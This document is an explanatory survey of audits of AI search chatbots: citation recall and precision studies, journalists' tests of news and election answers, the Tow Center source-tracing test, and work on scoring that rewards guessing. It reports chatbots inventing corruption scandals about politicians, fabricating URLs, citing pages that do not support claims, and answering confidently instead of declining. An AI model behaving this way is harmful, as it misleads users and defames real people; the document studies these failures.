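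A chatbot could reach perfect precision but low recall with one good link in a long answer, or high recall but low precision by attaching dozens of pages to every sentence. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two, called citation F1, which is about 55% for the bridge example. They count whole sentences instead of atomic claims, which makes recall strict, so the sentence about Ada Holt fails even though half of it is supported.

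### What the audit found

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 70.9% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 70.6% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 18.9% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 57.6% | 4.50 |

The average recall of 51.5% isn't close to the figure for any of the four systems, though people often quote it as typical. YouChat rarely cited anything, which pulls the average down. Without YouChat, the average is 65.0%.

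Bing Chat had by far the most accurate citations. Its precision stayed between 86.8% and 92.9% on all 12 types of query, so a user who followed a link would usually find support for the sentence citing it. But about four in ten of its sentences were not fully supported by citations, and its recall, the share that were, varied much more by query type, from 49.2% to 74.1%. Recall was lowest for questions whose answers lie in a table but not in any single cell.

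The other systems also did worse on harder questions. Average recall was 63.4% for Google queries with a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a search finds no page that answers the question, the system writes sentences that the search results can't support. Joren and colleagues later saw similar behaviour when they gave models text without enough information to answer the question.

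One answer printed in the paper repeats Bard's false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first direct image of an exoplanet. Unlike Bard's answer, it includes a link, to a NASA page about the first exoplanet that researchers confirmed using Webb. Retrieving a page on the right subject did not prevent the error, and the paper marks the citation as giving no support.

### Useful answers and accurate citations

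The systems whose answers annotators rated most useful had the least accurate citations. The correlation between rated usefulness and citation precision was −0.96.

This number is less impressive than it looks. It can be reproduced from the four systems' averages alone, so it rests on four points, and their usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale. It does not show that a given chatbot's more useful answers have worse citations.

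Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to copying. Text copied from a page is almost always supported by that page, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately. Its sentences scored 44.1 against their sources on BLEU, a measure of shared wording, while the other systems scored 22.3 to 30.0. The explanation fits Bing Chat well but the others less well, since perplexity.ai copied least and still had the second-highest precision.

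*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provided better evidence on individual answers. It showed users two anonymous answers side by side and collected about 12,000 votes. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether the citations supported the claims. Answers with more supporting citations won more votes, and so did answers with more irrelevant ones, with effects of nearly the same size (0.29 and 0.27 in the paper's statistical model). These are correlations, but they suggest that users reward links without checking what the pages contain.

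### What recall and precision leave out

Neither formula measures whether a statement is true, so a false statement gets full marks if the cited page supports it, while a true statement without a citation gets none. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are measuring verifiability, meaning how easily a reader can check an answer, rather than factual accuracy.

True sentences without a citation are common. *ReportBench* (2025) tested research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. In reports from OpenAI's agent, 79% of cited statements matched their source, while 96% of uncited statements were true. The figures for Google's Gemini agent were 73% and 92%. Models with web access did the fact-checking, and the uncited statements may have been safer claims, so these results don't justify leaving citations out.

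In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) directly compared how well citations support a text with how accurate the text is. In September 2026 they collected Google's AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. One unsupported statement told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head. A model graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and accuracy was unrelated to citation support.

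Low recall also doesn't show whether the model made a claim up or left out the citation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back clinical claims with exact quotations. For Claude Opus 5, the share of claims counted as supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1% when the grader could search everything the model had read for the missing evidence. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found claims in chatbot answers that were based on pages the system had retrieved but not cited. Claims that matched no retrieved page were less reliable.

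### Later audits

Later audits mostly replaced the human annotators with language models, which made it affordable to check tens of thousands of citations. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes one of these audits, SourceCheckup, which tested medical statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports SourceCheckup's finding that the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses from seven models. Even GPT-4o with web search left about 30% of individual statements unsupported. The first range looks much worse because a single unsupported statement makes the whole response count as not fully supported. If 30% of statements are unsupported, independently of one another, 83% of five-statement responses contain at least one unsupported statement.

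*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 debate and expert questions to public search chatbots and research agents. GPT-5 then judged whether each listed source supported each statement, about 80,000 pairs in all. The paper's "citation accuracy" is close to citation precision, the share of citations whose page supports the statement. Its "citation thoroughness" is the share of all supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites. This differs from recall, because an answer with one good link per sentence can score badly if other listed pages also support those sentences.

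In August 2025, GPT-5's research mode reached 79.1% accuracy and 87.5% thoroughness, compared with 31.4% and 17.9% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. Some of the other results are hard to reconcile. For Perplexity's research mode, 58.0% of citations were accurate, or three to four per answer, yet 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support in any listed source. The paper also gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. GPT-5's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human checkers (0.62).

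The choice of grader can more than double the measured rate of unsupported claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic graders on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's search chatbot. One marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and the other marked 11.0%.

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025), like *DeepTRACE*, judges each citation separately, in reports on 100 demanding research tasks. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) argues that this underrates sentences that combine information from several pages, which the 2023 rule for partial support was meant to handle. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models, taking some of their questions from *DeepResearch Bench*. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured both recall and precision for AI-Q, an open-source research agent from Nvidia.

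| Audit | Systems | Share that the cited page supports |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search chatbots, early 2023 | 64% to 90% of citations |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Research agents and models with search, 2025 | 78% to 94% of citations |
| *ReportBench* | OpenAI's and Google's research agents, 2025 | 79% and 73% of cited statements |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Research modes, and GPT-5 with search, 2025 | 31% to 79% of citations |
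| Onweller and colleagues | 11 leading commercial models, 2026 | 39% to 77% of cited claims |
| Hirsch and colleagues | AI-Q, 2026 | 88% of citations |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google's AI Overviews on health, 2026 | 57% of cited statements |

The range for *DeepResearch Bench* comes from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), which also reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are invented. An audit that excludes pages that won't open will miss these. Subject matter probably affects the results too. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports a 2026 count, covering other kinds of Google query, in which only about 11% of 98,020 claims were insufficiently supported.

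### How far the 2023 figures still hold

The 2023 percentages no longer describe any current product, but later results are both above and below the 2023 average precision of 74.5%. None of the later audits repeats the 2023 queries with human annotators, so they cannot show how much citations have improved. The graders, questions and counting rules all changed, so the table does not show that citations got worse in 2026.

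The task has also become harder, because a search chatbot in 2023 typically wrote a paragraph from a few pages, whereas a research agent may write a long report from dozens. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their search tools. When the limit rose from two uses to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to pages on the right topic, so a reader who checked them quickly would not have noticed the problem.

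AI-Q is the closest comparison with the original audit because Hirsch and colleagues report both recall and precision. Across 50 research tasks, its recall was 64.5% and its precision 87.6%, close to Bing Chat's 58.7% and 89.5% in the audit. However, AI-Q's texts were much longer, and a model graded them.

They also traced the unsupported sentences in a smaller set of 20 tasks to the component where each error first appeared. For about 85% of the errors, this was the component that coordinates the work and writes the final report. In roughly 31% of all the errors, the component responsible had made up the claim. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing or incomplete citation for something in its notes. Adding an instruction not to use information without a citation raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% on the 50 tasks, but each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so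 the true gain could be much smaller.

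## Journalists grade answers about news and elections

Since 2023, journalists and election specialists have tested chatbots by asking about subjects they know and judging whether the whole answer would mislead anyone. This catches more kinds of error than a citation audit, but the results depend heavily on who judges the answers and what they count as a fault.

### News questions in 2023

Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism at Northwestern University, fact-checked 15 of Bing's answers to news questions less than two weeks after Microsoft launched the chatbot. According to Roblog's *Can We Trust Search Engines with Generative AI?*, he found factual inaccuracies in seven of them (47%), though 15 answers are too few for a precise rate. He also found sentences whose linked pages did not contain the claim. The links to news outlets made these claims, some true and some false,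 look better supported than they were.

In one answer, Bing dated a train derailment in Ohio to 9 February, but it happened on 3 February, as Willison (2023) noted. News outlets had covered the accident from the start, so the right date was online. Bing may have taken the wrong date from a later article, but nobody has confirmed this.

In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, Bing and Bard both reported a ceasefire that did not exist. Bard told a Bloomberg reporter that both sides were committed to keeping the peace, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Bard, Bing Chat Provide Inaccurate Report On Israel-Hamas Conflict*. Bing wrote that the ceasefire "signals an end to the immediate bloodshed".

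The war was the top news story worldwide, so accurate reports were easy to find. The false claim of a ceasefire may have come from articles about an earlier truce, such as the one in May 2021. On 9 October, Bard also stated that the death toll had passed 1,300 on 11 October. Old articles can't explain that error, because no accurate page could have given a death toll for a future date.

### Bing Chat and three elections

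AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, and AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, ran a much larger test that autumn. AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI and elections* (2023) covers Bing Chat's answers about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, all held in October 2023.

Political scientists, computer scientists and data journalists helped to draft questions that voters might ask about candidates, polls, voting procedures and parties' positions. Software then submitted the questions to Bing Chat from Swiss and German internet addresses, using a fresh browser each time and Bing's default settings. Bing's defences against automated users limited the team to 867 of the 3,515 questions it had written. The team repeated these between 21 August and 2 October and collected 5,759 answers.

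Thirteen people graded 1,374 of the answers. Each answer had one grader, who consulted a second if unsure. The graders classed an answer as a "factual error" if it contained any false statement. They classed an answer without errors as evasive if Bing refused to answer, changed the subject, challenged the question or added a disclaimer, and the rest as accurate. They found errors in 420 answers (31%) and classed 538 (39%) as evasive and 416 (30%) as accurate.

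| Language of the question | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error | Errors among answers that were not evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| German | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |

Bing seems to have made fewer errors in French than in German, but only because it evaded more of the French questions. When it answered directly, it was wrong about equally often in the two languages, and twice as often as in English. The last column somewhat overstates how often Bing failed when it tried to answer, because a correct answer with a disclaimer counts as evasive.

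For most of these questions, correct information was online. The team asked 13 times in German which candidates were running in Hesse. Bing named outdated candidates on 21 August, gave the right ones on 24 August and was wrong again a week later. It answered correctly only about a fifth of the time, although the correct names were available from the beginning. It often wrongly named Volker Bouffier, a former state premier who had retired from politics more than a year earlier. The error rate did not fall as the elections approached and more information appeared.

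Bing often gave wrong polling figures even when it linked to a source with the correct ones. On 12 September, it put the Freie Wähler, a Bavarian party, at 4% in an answer about the latest polls. Forecasts that day ranged from 12% to 17%, according to AlgorithmWatch. Incorrect answers also cited SRF, the Swiss public broadcaster, and an official Swiss website for voters, though both had accurate information.

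The most serious errors were invented scandals. Bing generated a false claim that a Swiss member of parliament had taken money from a pharmaceutical lobby group to promote the legalisation of cannabis products. When the team repeated a question of this kind, Bing never produced the same story twice. That suggests hallucination in the narrow sense, because a system repeating a false page would probably have given the same story each time.

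### What Microsoft fixed

AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of the questions in early October, before publishing its first results. Microsoft replied that it had already improved Bing, which now based its answers on the top search results. It had also corrected some of the answers. In a press statement, Microsoft recommended a stricter setting called "Precise" for sensitive topics, though Bing still opened in the "Balanced" setting that the team had used.

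The team then repeated the six questions and added 14 that Microsoft had not seen. Bing now gave correct polling figures for Bavaria in both of its answers. It also correctly described the scandal over an antisemitic leaflet involving Hubert Aiwanger, the leader of the Freie Wähler. But when the team asked a different question about Aiwanger, Bing refused to discuss him. Bing had previously recommended four Telegram channels for news of the Swiss elections, three of which were extremist or leaned that way. This time it declined to recommend any, and it answered in English although the question was in German.

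Bing still mixed up Swiss candidates, parties and cantons, and in two of three new attempts it still made up a reason for corruption allegations against a politician. One answer falsely said he had sat on an airline's board. Some of these answers cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about Bing's errors. The retest was small, but it suggests that Microsoft had mostly corrected particular answers and blocked particular topics.

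### Twenty-two broadcasters and thirty questions

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot (the new name for Bing Chat) questions about the news. Its journalists graded 362 answers on subjects they knew well and found significant issues in 51% of them. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reported that Gemini did worst, with significant issues in more than 60% of its answers, and Perplexity did best, at just over 40%.

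The BBC then extended the test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of the same four products in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to 30 core questions and 353 answers to extra questions about local and national news. The published percentages come from the core questions.

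The questions were based on real searches and included "Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The organisers preferred questions on which the most broadcasters had published something, and did not look for ones that the chatbots were likely to get wrong. Broadcasters that normally block AI systems from their websites lifted the blocks during the test, so relevant reporting was online and open to the chatbots.

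Journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether it added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. For each criterion they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An issue was significant if it had a material effect on that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, significant issues were errors that "could materially mislead the reader", and minor errors that would not mislead counted as "some issues".

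By this standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems affected 31%, accuracy problems 20% and missing context 14%. The 20% includes inaccurate quotations, which the journalists rated separately. The accuracy column below excludes these quotations and is based on the counts in the EBU's appendix.

| Product | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
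|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with significant issues but the fewest with significant factual errors. If inaccurate quotations are also counted, the error rate for each of the four products is between 18% and 22%. Gemini's main problem was sourcing, because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page and 54% attributed information to a broadcaster or other source in a way that readers could not check.

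The test may have caused part of Gemini's poor results. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which ordinary users rarely add. EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by writing "according to NPR" without using an NPR page. About 34% of the other three products' answers had significant issues, so Gemini's results raised the overall figure considerably.

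Many of the factual errors came from old information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, weeks after his death and the election of Leo XIV. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date Francis died. In another answer, Copilot used a BBC article from 2006 to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

Journalists grading answers for context found an omission in a ChatGPT answer about climate change. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024. The source did list 219 events, but the researchers had enough information to study only 29 of them in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, which is most of the events studied rather than roughly a tenth.

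The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 core answers, so chance accounts for some of the spread. Chatbots may also work less well in some languages, and some journalists may have been stricter than others, even though all received the same definitions and examples. The EBU did not design the study to separate these causes.

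### Whether the chatbots improved

Only the BBC took part in both rounds. The share of the answers it graded that had a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, based on 237 answers in the second round. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini's fell from 46% to 25% and Copilot also improved, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. The share that failed to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%.

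Two changes to the test make this comparison less certain. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which would tend to hide progress. But the organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance. Fewer of them therefore concerned developing stories, which are difficult for chatbots, and this would make the second round easier.

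DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the broadcasters hope to continue the research on a rolling basis, but they do not appear to have published a 2026 round. Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, and the EBU concludes that it would have to change the method to run such tests regularly. Diakopoulos no longer grades answers himself. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* describes a workshop at which his team asked 23 journalists what a standard test for news should contain.

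### Forum AI and the American midterms

In May 2026 the company Forum AI published *Introducing NewsBench*, which describes a test graded mostly by language models instead of people. The company put 3,136 questions about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts from both American parties helped define a good answer. Forum AI then adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time, and used them to grade 12,542 answers for accuracy, neutrality and quality of sources.

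About 30% of all answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. For questions about elections, the overall error rate was nearly 36% (Bloomberg, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026), and Grok's was nearly 52% (The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026).

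In one answer, Gemini wrote that health insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act were rising by 65% to 67% in Arkansas, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotations to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier. NPR had correctly attributed them online to his daughter, Adelita Grijalva, so this was a wrong-subject error. Many of the other errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars. Forum AI counted these too, whereas EBU's journalists could have rated them as minor.

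Claude had the highest average score for source quality, despite making many factual errors. Like the EBU's results for Gemini, this is evidence that good sourcing and factual accuracy do not always go together.

The AI judges add uncertainty, because they disagreed with the experts in 14% of cases, more than ChatGPT's error rate. The 14% apparently covers neutrality and sources as well as accuracy, so it can't be used to work out how many of the factual errors were real. The gap between 9% and 41% is probably too large for misjudgements to explain, unless the judges made many more mistakes with one chatbot's style than with another's.

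Other tests from 2026 produced very different results for elections. An American nonprofit, whose work CyberScoop covered, had users in six swing states submit questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI. In 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained factual errors, such as wrong candidates or false guidance about polling sites. Neither system made any errors in a 2026 follow-up in three of those states. Demos, a British think tank, found misinformation in response to 34% of its questions about three Scottish constituencies, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*. Chatbots invented scandals, gave wrong election dates and told voters they needed identification when they did not.

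Some of the difference comes from the questions asked. Forum AI's "voting-relevant topics" include Iran, the economy and AI as well as election procedures, and a long answer about Iran has more room for error than the address of a polling station. Companies have also worked on the practical questions. Claude refers American users to TurboVote, run by the nonprofit Democracy Works, and OpenAI announced a partnership with the same nonprofit for the 2026 midterms. Neither arrangement would help a voter in Scotland, or do much to improve answers about what a candidate has said or done.

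### Objections to the grading

Broadcasters have an interest in showing that chatbots handle news badly. They compete with chatbots for readers, and in the EBU report they ask for more control over how AI companies use their work and urge regulators to act. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the study, is suing OpenAI over copyright. AlgorithmWatch used its results to call for regulation, and Forum AI has a commercial reason to promote the judges it built.

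As a precaution, EBU did not show graders which product had written an answer, and project teams checked every rating of "significant" for evidence. The teams do not seem to have looked as hard for serious errors that graders had missed, so their check was more likely to lower the figures than to raise them. EBU also published many of the answers with the journalists' objections, and outsiders can easily check simple facts, such as who was pope in May 2025. Self-interest could have had more influence on judgements about tone and context, which are harder to check.

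The word "issue" causes more confusion. Tom's Guide's *45% of AI-generated news is wrong, new study warns* treats every significant issue as an error, but an answer could be entirely true and still fall into the 45% because it had no links. Depending on the threshold, the same ratings support very different figures:

| What counts as a fault | Share of EBU's core answers |
|---|---|
| A significant factual inaccuracy | 17% |
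| A significant factual inaccuracy or inaccurate quotation | 20% |
| Any factual inaccuracy, even a minor one | 48% |
| A significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Any issue at all | 81% |

Forum AI's widely quoted 90% failure rate for election answers also counts more than factual errors. About 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so the other 54% failed only on neutrality or sources. Claude, for example, cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when asked what form of government the United States has. That is an odd source, but citing it doesn't make the answer false. Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, nevertheless claimed in a headline that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time".

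EBU's graders also knew that they were reading text from AI, though not which product had written it. People who expect errors may search harder for them and judge the text more harshly. This would matter little for a wrong date but could affect whether a grader thinks a short answer lacks context. Researchers can reduce the role of judgement by using questions that fact-checkers have already settled, as Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* did with 100 questions about the 2024 British general election. However, results from such questions are a weaker guide to how well chatbots answer questions like "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

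Google has raised a different objection, to the way testers reach a chatbot. Before later state elections in Germany, AlgorithmWatch tested Gemini through an API, a connection meant for software developers. Google replied that ordinary users do not reach Gemini this way. It said that it could not reproduce the answers in its app or on its website, and that Gemini blocked election questions there as intended. The objection does not apply to the 2023 audit, which used Bing's public website, or to the EBU's study, which tested the free consumer products.

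None of these studies had a human baseline. The EBU acknowledges that news organisations make similar mistakes, but says they have procedures for admitting and correcting them. That is a real difference, although it does not show how often the same graders would find a significant issue in a journalist's work. A reporter's three-sentence answer about tariffs might also lose marks for context. The ratings can therefore show that chatbots mislead people about the news, but not how much more often than a human writer would. The organisers could have measured the difference by mixing short answers by journalists in with the chatbots' answers, without telling the graders which were which.

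## The Tow Center test and the choice between answering and declining

In February 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked where each came from. Anyone can check which newspaper published a given paragraph, whereas deciding if a short answer about tariffs lacks context takes judgement. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, and most of them rarely declined to answer.

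### Two hundred excerpts

The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 news publishers and selected an excerpt from every article by hand. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. Some of the publishers had deals with AI companies, some were suing them, and some blocked their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The researchers gave each excerpt to eight tools (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and Grok 3) and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries.

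They graded three things, the article, the publisher and the address, and gave each response one of six labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | All three were right |
| Correct but incomplete | Some were right and the rest were missing |
| Partially incorrect | Some were right and others were wrong |
| Completely incorrect | All three were wrong or missing |
| Not provided | The tool gave no information |
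| Crawler blocked | The publisher blocks the tool's crawler |

Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times. Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered.

Some of these errors were worse than others. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, and it sometimes named the right article but made up the URL. A reader could still find that article by its headline, but an answer that names the wrong article is no help. The 60% figure apparently includes both kinds of error.

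Blocked crawlers explain only some of the failures. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, yet it declined most often. Ten of them allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct response. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, which blocked its crawler. It may have found the text quoted on other sites or ignored the block.

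### How far the 60% figure reaches

Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, reported the result for Fortune under a headline about what happens when these tools "cite sources", which is broader than what the Tow Center tested. The Tow Center tested whether a tool could trace a pasted excerpt, whereas Liu and colleagues had examined the links in ordinary answers in 2023. Few people ask a chatbot to trace an excerpt, and the researchers acknowledge that their design may not reflect typical use. A tool that fails at this could still answer a question about the news correctly. Citing more doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant correlation between how often six models cited pages and how often they were right.

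The researchers kept only excerpts that Google could trace, so Google was bound to succeed on all of them. The test therefore shows that chatbots failed at a task that was easy for a search engine, but not how often a search engine would fail on excerpts chosen at random. The researchers also ran each query only once, and they selected publishers for their range of dealings with AI companies, so the percentages would probably change with a different set of publishers.

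OpenAI, Google and xAI have since replaced the models behind these products, so critics were right to object when people cited the study in 2026 as if it were current. The Tow Center does not appear to have repeated the test. The most similar later study is the *AI News Audit* (2026) from the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University in Canada, which tested four models with questions about Canadian news stories. With search on, 52% of the answers linked to a Canadian outlet and 28% named one. These figures measure how often news organisations get credit, so they are weak evidence of whether the models have become better at finding the source of a text.

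### More right answers and more wrong ones

Perplexity Pro cost $20 a month and Grok 3 cost $40. Both gave more right answers and more wrong answers than their free counterparts. The researchers attribute this mainly to the paid tools' tendency to give a definite answer when they could have declined. Grok 3 gave at most 12 more right answers than Grok 2, because 94% of its 200 responses were wrong.

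One tool can answer more questions correctly than another and also give more wrong answers. In a made-up example, two tools each receive 100 questions. Tool A answers all of them, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Tool B answers 50, getting 45 right and 5 wrong, and declines the rest.

| Measure | Tool A | Tool B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 60% | 45% | A |
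| Error rate: wrong answers out of all questions | 40% | 5% | B |
| Wrong answers out of answers given | 40% | 10% | B |
| Score, with a point for each right answer and a point off for each wrong one | 20 | 40 | B |

If the tools do equally well on the 50 questions that B answers, A gets 15 right and 35 wrong on the other 50. Whether those extra answers are worth having depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts *k* points, A scores 60 − 40*k* and B scores 45 − 5*k*, so B leads once *k* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. A person looking for ideas to check later may prefer A, but a reporter about to publish the answer should prefer B.

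No single measure in the table is enough. Accuracy is the same whether a tool answers wrongly or declines, and a tool could achieve an error rate of zero by declining every question. A useful report gives all three counts (right, wrong and declined) so that readers can decide how heavily to penalise wrong answers.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that the usual scoring encourages guessing, or in other words that tests teach models to behave like tool A. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" might still score below a fairly good answer containing made-up facts.

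OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a set of short factual questions with a separate category for those a model does not attempt. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on these questions, and the last two rows below follow from their figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong among answers given | 76% | 54% |
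| Right minus wrong, in percentage points | −51 | −4 |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the newer model, but deducting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes two ways a test score can influence a model. Companies favour versions that score well when they decide what to release, and they also train models on test questions, rewarding only answers that match the expected one. The paper finds that four older tests still used on leaderboards give no credit for declining to answer. It adds that a model can gain from guessing at random on a multiple-choice test, but needs at least some idea of the answer to gain from guessing on an open question.

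The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state the penalty in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of one point, and 90% means nine. For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of two points, but the formula gives three.

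Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold explicitly because the right level of caution varies between tests and a model cannot otherwise determine it. They also want the threshold included in the tests that companies already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench. In their view, a few special tests for hallucination, which they define as any plausible false statement, have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing. Adding search does not remove the incentive, since guessing still improves a model's expected score whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

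*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) provides direct evidence that rewards change this behaviour. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that rarely declined to answer, with a full reward for either a right answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in one set and 27.5% in another, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% of its earlier level. The model could have earned every reward by declining every question. According to the paper, it kept the answers it was confident about because this was the easiest way to collect the rewards and required the least change in behaviour.

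### Objections to the argument

The incentive also comes from human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that companies train models on these ratings, and that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hesitant one. New scoring rules for tests would not change those ratings.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further, arguing that better scoring cannot fix the problem because a language model has no internal way to detect when it lacks grounds for an answer. On this view, "I don't know" is another learned phrase, which the model produces when the context resembles contexts where it appeared in training.

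This seems too strong. The Qwen model's refusals were not random, and current models differ widely in how often they decline when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of trained memory without search, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise declining. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67). These figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong, which is more than half of the questions it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, so a low rate does not require much knowledge.

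In the same company's spring 2026 results, on an earlier set of questions, the ranking depended on the scoring rule. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but Artificial Analysis placed it third on net score, with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26).

Still, a penalty for mistakes works only if a model's confidence is some guide to whether it is right. In January 2026, hours after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, ChatGPT told Wired that the capture had not happened. The Tow Center asked it the same question two days after the attack and got a correct answer based on a web search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. A model that does not treat a question as needing a search is also unlikely to decline to answer it.

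In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Wei Xing argues that frequent refusals would also damage the product commercially, because users want a confident answer to any question. Xing adds that estimating confidence properly takes much more computation than guessing, so companies have little reason to do it in consumer products.

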